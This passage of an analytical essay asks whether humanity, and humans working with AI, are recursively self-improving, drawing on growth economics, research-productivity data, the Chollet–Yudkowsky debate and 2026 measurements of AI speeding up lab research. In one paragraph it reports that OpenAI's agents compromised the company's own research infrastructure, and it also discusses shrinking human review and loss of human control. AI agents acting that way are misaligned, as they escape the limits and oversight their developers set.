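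The three studies aren't independent, which strengthens Garfinkel's objection. Kremer and Hanson both use population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Most early figures for world output, including Roodman's, are population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. No plausible correction would make growth in 10,000 BC as fast as growth in 1900, so progress has certainly accelerated over the long run. It is much less certain that it accelerated gradually, as Kremer's loop predicts.

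### Why the population loop broke

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the curve of world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population soon departed from that curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Kremer's model can explain this. Population responds slowly to better technology, so when technology improves quickly, incomes rise before population catches up. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer. Better technology, which used to increase the number of inventors, therefore now tends to make families smaller. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population growth seems to slow this way wherever development is very high, and that population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical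 changes in fertility.

The number of researchers can rise for a while without population growth, because countries can train a larger share of their people for research. They have done so on a large scale, but the share can't go above 100 percent. Without another source of researchers, progress would eventually depend on φ alone.

### More researchers, less progress from each

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to measure this. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever people are trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so higher pay alone doesn't make a country appear to have more researchers.

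The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 35 percent growth a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) estimates that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the beginning, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted, but even the most cautious estimate is eightfold.

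In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while the growth rate of productivity has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or by half about every 13 years. Because this figure covers the whole economy, it includes progress from new technologies as well as old ones. Such a large fall suggests that new inventions have not made up for slowing progress within existing technologies.

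There are exceptions. Research productivity for cotton rose on one of the two measures, and research on some cancers became more productive for about a decade before its productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues mention that companies may do more research just to defend their market position, which could lower measured productivity without ideas becoming harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues calculate φ from these results by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows, then subtracting the answer from 1. For chips, productivity falls 6.8 percent a year and technology grows 35 percent, so the ratio is about 0.2 and φ is 0.8. For the whole economy, productivity falls 5.1 percent and technology grows about 1.5 percent, so the ratio is 3.4 and φ is −2.4. Diminishing returns are therefore weaker in chip research, even though its productivity fell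 faster. It fell faster because companies expanded chip research so quickly that they used up the easier improvements sooner.

The sign of φ depends on the unit used to measure technology, so a φ of −2.4 does not by itself show that each advance makes the next one harder, which would mean the economy fails even the loop condition. If technology were measured by the fourth power of productivity, a rise of 1.5 percent would count as about 6 percent. With the same history, the calculation would become 5.1/6 = 0.85, and φ would be 0.15, which is positive. A change of unit like this can't move φ from below 1 to above it, however. The reliable finding is therefore that φ is below 1, and that a fixed number of researchers could not have kept growth going at a constant rate.

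Later estimates differ on how far below 1 the exponent on the stock of ideas is. In 2018 Neves and Sequeira pooled several independent estimates and found that returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly. Two years later they found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which corresponds to a λ well below 1. Some of the slowdown that Bloom and colleagues attribute to ideas getting harder to find may therefore come from larger numbers of researchers duplicating one another's work.

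If the economy-wide figure is right, productivity growth would slow without more researchers. Starting from growth of 1.5 percent a year, a constant number of researchers would raise productivity by about 70 percent over a century, and growth would have fallen to about 0.25 percent a year by the end. If growth stayed at 1.5 percent, productivity would more than quadruple.

Past inventions still help, but much of their help goes into keeping up with harder problems, as the former Intel engineer Jed observed of chip design.

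### Chollet's argument

Chollet's essay of 2017, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, uses a similar picture of science to argue that humanity shows what recursive self-improvement really looks like. From the passages that MIRI and Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quote, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence always works within a body, an environment and a culture. Someone just as gifted as a modern scientist, born ten thousand years ago, would never have learned to read.
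2. People's circumstances therefore limit what they can do more than their brains do. This is why people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve all the outstanding problems or take over the world.
3. Most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. No single person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and if anyone builds such an AI, it will be civilization as a whole.
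4. Civilization is therefore already improving its own intelligence, and has been for a long time.
5. When one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Returns diminish and opposing forces appear. Science now has exponentially more resources than it used to, but its progress is roughly linear. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.
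6. AI will become one more tool in this process, and the process will continue at about the same pace.

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had already tried to explain step 5 with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each uses up to 100 units of effort on the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially, so an exponentially growing number of researchers produces only linear progress.

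The simulation doesn't establish this. An exponential fall would mean losing the same fraction each time, but the second researcher achieves 61 percent less than the first and the third only 21 percent less than the second. The decline also follows from the set-up, since the number of discoveries is fixed and none of them makes another easier or possible. The simulation therefore can't be used to measure how much one discovery helps the next. Chollet replies that discoveries which open up new fields become harder to find in the same way, but this assumes a limited supply of those too.

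### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through the 2017 essay point by point:

| Chollet | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| No method beats chance on every possible problem, so there is no general intelligence. | The real world has patterns, and some minds can use far more of them than others. People have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. |
| The cleverest people don't have extraordinary power. | Human brains are all nearly alike, so differences between people reveal little about much larger or faster minds. |
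| No single brain has designed a greater one. | Nobody could have reinvented Go alone and beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did. |
| Brains are not the bottleneck. | AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, even without new physics or biology experiments. |
| The loop is old, so better brains won't change it much. | A hydrogen bomb is a precedent for a supernova, but it doesn't make a supernova manageable. |
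| Bottlenecks keep self-improving systems roughly linear. | The world economy has worked around its bottlenecks and grown exponentially. |

The reply about human brains is convincing. Studying the cleverest chimpanzees would not have revealed what people could do, so we can't assume that the limits of the cleverest people apply to every possible mind. Chollet's evidence therefore doesn't rule out an AI that goes far beyond those limits, though the reply doesn't show that an AI would do so.

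The reply about the economy is less decisive. It refutes Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor. But Chollet's main example is science, and the economy grew exponentially partly because people put increasing effort into research. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that recent science has been linear, and blames bureaucracies for "shooting themselves in the foot". Bad institutions probably explain some of the slowdown. They are a less likely explanation for chips, where research productivity fell 18-fold even though competing private companies had strong reasons to use their researchers well.

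Chollet's own explanation of the slowdown creates a problem for step 2. He says that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. That happens because a human brain can hold a limited amount and each new person has to start from the beginning. If so, brains are a bottleneck after all, at least at the frontier of science, and a mind without those limits might slow down less.

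### Has progress been linear?

Crivello accepts much of Chollet's picture of civilization but says that progress has already been exponential. World population and income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose sharply. Crivello argues that the same pattern appears on every timescale, from the history of the universe to the few centuries since the Industrial Revolution.

Every exponential curve looks flat and then steep, no matter where it ends, so the shape alone doesn't show that the percentage rate of growth has risen. Crivello's other main point is that individuals such as Einstein and Newton push the frontier forward and a shortage of such people holds it back, whereas a successful AI could be copied a million times. Chollet says little in his essay about what would happen if people could copy their best researchers.

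The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, also agrees with parts of the essay but disagrees about the pace. He writes that scientific progress has been accelerating because people use it to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Barak expects this to continue mainly through better tools and understanding, with no special role for simulated geniuses. His examples are good evidence of a loop, but they don't show how strong it is, and he doesn't measure the acceleration.

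Chollet and Barak could both be right if returns are logarithmic, because a real loop would then produce growth only slightly faster than linear. Such weak returns are plausible for machine design, according to a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure, as the same decades can look very different:

| Measure | What happened |
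|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Exponential growth |
| Doublings of transistors per chip | Linear growth, about one every two years |
| Contribution of each chip researcher to the growth rate | Fell 18-fold in 43 years |
| World economic output | Accelerated over the long run, then grew more steadily |
| Understanding of physics, in Chollet's judgement | About as much progress in each half of the twentieth century |

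Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of important discoveries about every 20 years. Chollet rejects a similar measure, the number of patents, because it mostly reflects how many people work in a field. That is a fair criticism, but he relies instead on his own impression of how important the discoveries were. Importance has no standard unit, and someone else could reasonably judge the structure of DNA or the laser to be more important than he does.

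Bloom and colleagues have the same difficulty, because they count a new idea as a fixed *percentage* improvement. They admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Progress looks better against a different one. A farmer who adds the same number of bushels per acre every year makes a smaller percentage gain each time, but isn't getting worse at improving crops.

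The claim that improvements have helped people make further improvements doesn't depend on exponential growth. But an intelligence explosion, at least as Good described it, requires progress to become dramatically faster, and none of the usual measures shows that happening over the past fifty years.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad turns the evidence on growth into an argument about AI. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, targets the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that machines might reach human-level intelligence, and questions the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating. He gives five reasons for doubt:

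- **Burden of proof.** Sustained accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- **Harder ideas.** Finding ideas is like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy ones go first. New drugs approved per billion dollars of research, for instance, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- **Bottlenecks.** If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
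- **Physical limits.** Chips need energy, expensive factories and transistors larger than an atom.
- **Weak returns to computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't met the burden of proof. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a small difference between Alan Turing and an average person made a large difference to what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer.

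In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it, weighted by quality, divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, because computers had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research. The history of chips therefore suggests that recalcitrance rose, while Bostrom's argument needs it to fall.

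This is a good objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law. The argument from weak returns to computing power is less persuasive. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains, including in chess and Go ratings. But these are Elo ratings, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A linear rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, so this example depends on the choice of measure as much as Chollet's does.

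The argument that ideas are getting harder to find also doesn't rule out accelerating progress. In Kremer's model, both can happen, because more technology leads to more people looking for ideas. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, already allow for falling research productivity. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether the increase in people looking for ideas outweighs the increase in difficulty.

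### From the human record to AI

Thorstad says that ideas getting harder to find is "a feature of problems, not agents". If he is right, the estimates of φ are the part of the human record most relevant to AI, because a machine trying to improve chips would face the same physics as Intel's engineers. Even then, the estimates for chips and for the whole American economy are very different, and neither measures how hard it is to find better AI algorithms. Some of the slowdown may also come from the limits of human researchers, who have to spend longer and longer learning what others already know.

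The record on *L* applies much less directly to AI. Growth in the number of human researchers slowed because richer people had fewer children and because a child takes decades to become a scientist. Neither cause has to apply to every self-improving system. AI Impacts points out that limits set by human biology might change if machines could replace human labour. A larger economy could then pay for more research labour, as a larger harvest once fed more inventors.

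Vinding argues that improving intelligence depends on so much of the economy that the question becomes whether the economy as a whole can grow explosively, and sees recent growth as a reason for scepticism. This is a good reason if AI needs the rest of the economy as much as human researchers do, but it weakens as AI becomes able to do more of the economy's work itself.

This also limits what we can infer from the long-run curves. Roodman gets his date of 2047 by extending an acceleration that depended largely on population, and that mechanism has stopped working. Chollet extends a linear trend from a period when every researcher was human. Each forecast can be right for its stated reason only if the cause of the past trend continues, and AI could change that cause.

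## Whether people working with AI meet the stricter definition

For decades people have used machines in almost all their research, and until recently machines did no research on their own. So perhaps we should test the two together as a single system, as Tyler proposed in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*.

Tyler argues that an intelligence explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, not a machine that surpasses every human, as Good thought. He says "the man-machine symbiosis" already does this. When Tyler learned to program, he wrote in machine code for a computer with 32K of memory and spent much of his time saving space. Programs later took over that work, along with tidying code, testing it and finding mistakes in it, and nobody could now design a processor without computers.

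Tyler also uses this against the constant-brain argument. Networks of people and machines design modern machines, and those networks keep improving even if individual brains don't.

Tyler also predicted that people would leave this system gradually, with no sudden jump in speed. Machines would take over one kind of task at a time, while people kept checking the machines' programs. As people came to trust the results, they would require code reviews less often.

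By 2026 the leading AI laboratories worked much like this. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a few percent of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar figure for his company that spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Anthropic's engineers mostly direct and check the work, and an automated reviewer also reads each proposed change.

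Tyler was less right about the pace. Most people wouldn't call going from a few percent to 80 percent in fifteen months gradual. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites an even faster change at Anthropic, which reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier.

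He also expected growing trust to make reviews rarer. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can read it. That gives a company a reason to review less even if it doesn't trust the code. Trust can also fall. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

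### Business as usual

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a claim much like Tyler's in an interview with Patel in October 2025. "We've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time," he said. He sees compilers, search engines, code editors, autocomplete and coding agents as stages of one long speed-up, and he called the recursive self-improvement that AI laboratories talk about "business as usual". Karpathy once looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the figures for economic growth but couldn't find them. Each technology spread so slowly that growth stayed at about 2 percent a year, and he expects the same of AI.

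Patel replied that growth was perhaps a tenth of today's 2 percent before the Industrial Revolution, so it could jump again. He argued that an AI that can fully replace a worker is different from a search engine because it adds labour. Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by 10 percent or more a year for decades when they had plenty of capable people and a lot of catching up to do. Billions of artificial workers, each starting companies and inventing products, might produce similar growth worldwide. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over calculations people used to do for a living, and that he was suspicious of growth figures from before the Industrial Revolution.

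His suspicion is reasonable, given how bad the early data are. But Karpathy combines two independent claims. The loop can be thousands of years old and still change pace, as it did in Hanson's account of farming and industry. Karpathy also agreed with Patel that AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, meaning one whose percentage growth rate rises. He then predicted steady growth of 2 percent, which is an ordinary exponential. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls his position indefensible, partly because he seems to deny the premise that AI will match people in general. I think that premise is the real disagreement. Karpathy doesn't expect "a fully general human in a box" to arrive suddenly, so he never quite says what would happen to growth if one did.

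In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the use of existing AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguishes this from an AI updating its own code with no help. Like Karpathy, he describes progress as one smooth curve, but he expects it to keep getting faster and suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. The word "larval" presupposes that the partial loop will become a complete one.

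Vinding agrees that people use their latest tools to build the next ones, but points out that this has so far brought continued growth without an abrupt explosion. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, they would soon be waiting for chips and energy.

Karpathy, Altman and Vinding accept that the loop exists but disagree about its strength. AI research is one of the few fields where people have tried to measure that strength.

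### How much slower AI research would go without AI

The test is to take a tool away and see how much discovery slows down. Most of the laboratories' own figures measure how much work gets done, which is easier to measure.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Some of the extra work also wouldn't have been done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but without Claude, Anthropic would have left the errors unfixed rather than spend that time on them.

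By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people. Researchers who run experiments were also running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents.

Tests on fixed research tasks come closer to measuring discovery. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the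 gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. So the models can often suggest a better step when a researcher has made a mistake, but they would also have abandoned many good choices.

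### Trials with the tool taken away

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run trials in which people do some tasks without AI. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

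METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an average speed-up of 6 percent, with 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

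These numbers are probably too low, because many developers refused to give up AI. Some wouldn't join the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without it. A developer compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This shows that people have come to depend on the tool, but not how much faster it makes them, since working without a tool can feel slow to anyone who is used to having it.

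### From code to progress

The best evidence about AI research itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's index, which combines models' scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

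Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

These estimates let us roughly calculate how much slower progress would be without AI. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would run at 1.2 units a year, which is 40 percent slower than now. If progress now runs at 1.4 units instead, with AI still accounting for 80 percent of the increase, it would be about 23 percent slower without AI. Progress may depend on AI more than this, since researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period.

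| Measure | With AI, compared with before or without it |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, 2026 against 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic researchers' own median estimate of their output, March 2026 | about 4 times as much |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve, all causes | about 2 times as fast |
| The same speed, counting only AI's share | about 1.7 times as fast |
| Open-source developers' time per task, late 2025 | 4 to 18 percent less |

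One would expect the gap between the top and the middle of the table if coding is only part of the job. If coding made up 57 percent of the work of improving a model and became eight times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would take half as long.

An increase from 1 to about 1.7 is a large effect for a tool that hardly existed three years earlier. It is enough to conclude that AI research now contains a loop in which AI helps to produce better AI that helps more, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But after one doubling of speed, it is too early to tell whether the multiplication factor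 is above or below 1. The index also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" depends on how its designers spaced out the scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

### Depth from the machines, closure from the people

Humanity's trouble with the depth condition was that nobody can redesign a researcher's brain. An AI model is much easier to change. In Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, two researchers at Meta list five things that an AI could learn to improve:

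- its weights, which ordinary training already changes;
- its training data, as when a model writes its own practice problems;
- its objective, as when a model grades its own answers;
- its architecture;
- the code that runs the whole process.

AI systems had made a start on each of these by the end of 2025, but Weston and Foerster still considered it theoretical for a system to use all five to design successively better versions of itself.

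People working with AI can change the workings of something that thinks, which libraries and notebooks never let them do. When Claude helps write the code that trains its successor, it comes close to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that replaces its own memory algorithm, except that the better mechanism ends up in the next model. That model then does part of the thinking about the one after it.

If only one part of a system can be redesigned, it seems better to judge the system by how much of the thinking that part does than to require every part to improve. Yampolskiy would probably say that redesigning one part is not enough, because the scientists remain unenhanced. But requiring every part to improve would also exclude a seed AI that keeps its old processor. At OpenAI, agents wrote more code, monitored more experiments and gave more technical help as 2026 went on, but high-level planning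 remained a minimal fraction of their output, and unenhanced people still decide what to investigate.

AI on its own has the opposite problem and doesn't meet the closure requirement. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR was less sure than Anthropic that AI still depended on people enough to be safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

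If people and AI count as one system, this human help comes from inside it, since the system includes the people who choose the goals, pay the bills and build the chips. Such a system can have both the depth that people lack and the closure that AI lacks. This is the strongest argument that something has changed since 2008, when Tyler's symbiosis had to rely on keyboards and compilers.

The boundary has to be very wide, though, because a laboratory and its models still depend on outside suppliers. Altman imagines robots that could eventually run the whole supply chain, digging up minerals, driving trucks and operating factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Until then, a closed system would have to include most of the world economy, which again raises the question of whether all of that counts as one system.

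If people belong to one system when an improvement by one can reach the others, each laboratory is trying to be a partly separate system by keeping its work secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Hanson's UberTool had the same policy. The laboratories don't entirely succeed in separating themselves, because researchers change jobs and anyone can pay to use the models.

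### Improving people as well

Weston and Foerster propose "co-improvement" as an alternative to self-improvement. In their proposal, companies build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing mistakes, and both the people and the AI become more capable. Weston and Foerster would first design tests of how well a model collaborates on research, and then train models to do better on them, as companies have already done for coding.

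Weston and Foerster expect research done jointly by people and AI to be safer, because people can steer it at each step, and faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things. Anthropic's co-founder Clark (2025), in *Import AI 437*, called this a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. The claim about speed looks like the weaker one. It holds only while people speed up the research more than they slow it down, and code at Anthropic is already waiting for human reviewers. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. After that, a laboratory in a race would need a reason other than speed to keep people involved, because involving them would slow it down.

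Co-improvement would also bring people themselves closer to the stricter definition if it made them better researchers, not just better equipped ones. There is little sign of this yet. Turkish students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions where other teams help them with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said that small favours between colleagues create "mutual awareness", and called each one that Claude does instead "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

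A few remarks from employees don't show that researchers are getting worse, and an expert who no longer fixes other people's scripts can spend that time on something more useful. But if Muthukrishna and Henrich are right that people do much of their thinking through one another, a laboratory where everyone talks mainly to AI agents could weaken the connections among its people even as its total output rises.

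### What might hold the loop back

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organizations set. For example, a model might find promising drugs very fast, but the drugs would still need years of clinical trials. The paper treats such bottlenecks as things to study and reform, not as permanent facts.

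This argument applies more to humanity as a whole than to AI laboratories, because a laboratory can train a better model without hospitals changing. The same events could therefore look like rapid self-improvement when only the laboratory is counted, but like a much slower process when all of humanity is counted, including its courts, hospitals and schools.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can do all of AI research. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

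Patel thinks the checkable part will be enough. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point that models show little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. But they solved the problem without those abilities, and Patel argues that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand something, whereas AI researchers mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it.

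That answers the point about rejected papers fairly well, since a laboratory could make a lot of progress with agents whose papers nobody would publish. It works less well for expensive experiments. An agent can try a thousand ways to speed up a small program and keep the best, but full-sized training runs cost too much for that, so someone has to judge in advance which few are worth doing. People still seem to be better at this kind of judgement. How far AI can go without it depends largely on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models, which is where the agents that studied weak supervisors had trouble.

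In November 2026, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still maintains that current models lack some basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

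The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, sees a more than 50 percent chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, a more limited ability than running mines and chip plants, as the robots Altman describes would do.

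Patel and Erdil are forecasting slightly different things, since AI could match every human expert years before machines did all the work in the economy, especially the physical work. But on Patel's forecast, AI could soon supply its own research judgement and the system of people and AI would last only a few years, while on Erdil's it could easily last more than a decade.

### Is it still humanity?

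The fastest-improving part of this system is not human, so "humanity" may no longer be the right name for it.

One answer is that the word "humanity" has always covered more than human bodies. The fastest-improving part of humanity hasn't been biological since people learned to write. Vinding even treats the brain as one tool among many, which we need for nearly everything we do but which is rarely enough on its own. AI models also learned mostly from text that people wrote. If a society with libraries and computers is still humanity, a society with AI would seem to be too.

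The other answer is that a library stored what people had worked out but did none of the improving, whereas Claude proposes experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. If systems like it came to do most of the research, saying that "humanity" had improved itself would credit people with work they had mostly watched, and could suggest that they were in charge. Karpathy thinks all of this is business as usual, but he expects people to gradually lose both their understanding of what is happening and their control over it.

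The removal test can help decide between these answers if we apply it to both AI and people. Without AI, research in the laboratories of late 2026 would slow by perhaps 40 percent but continue. It would soon stop if there were no people to set its goals, pay for it, make its chips and keep the power running. Because the system still can't do without people, "humanity" remains a fair name for it, though Tyler's "man-machine civilisation" is more informative. "Humanity" would be the wrong name if research one day carried on without people, even if the machines had learned everything from us.
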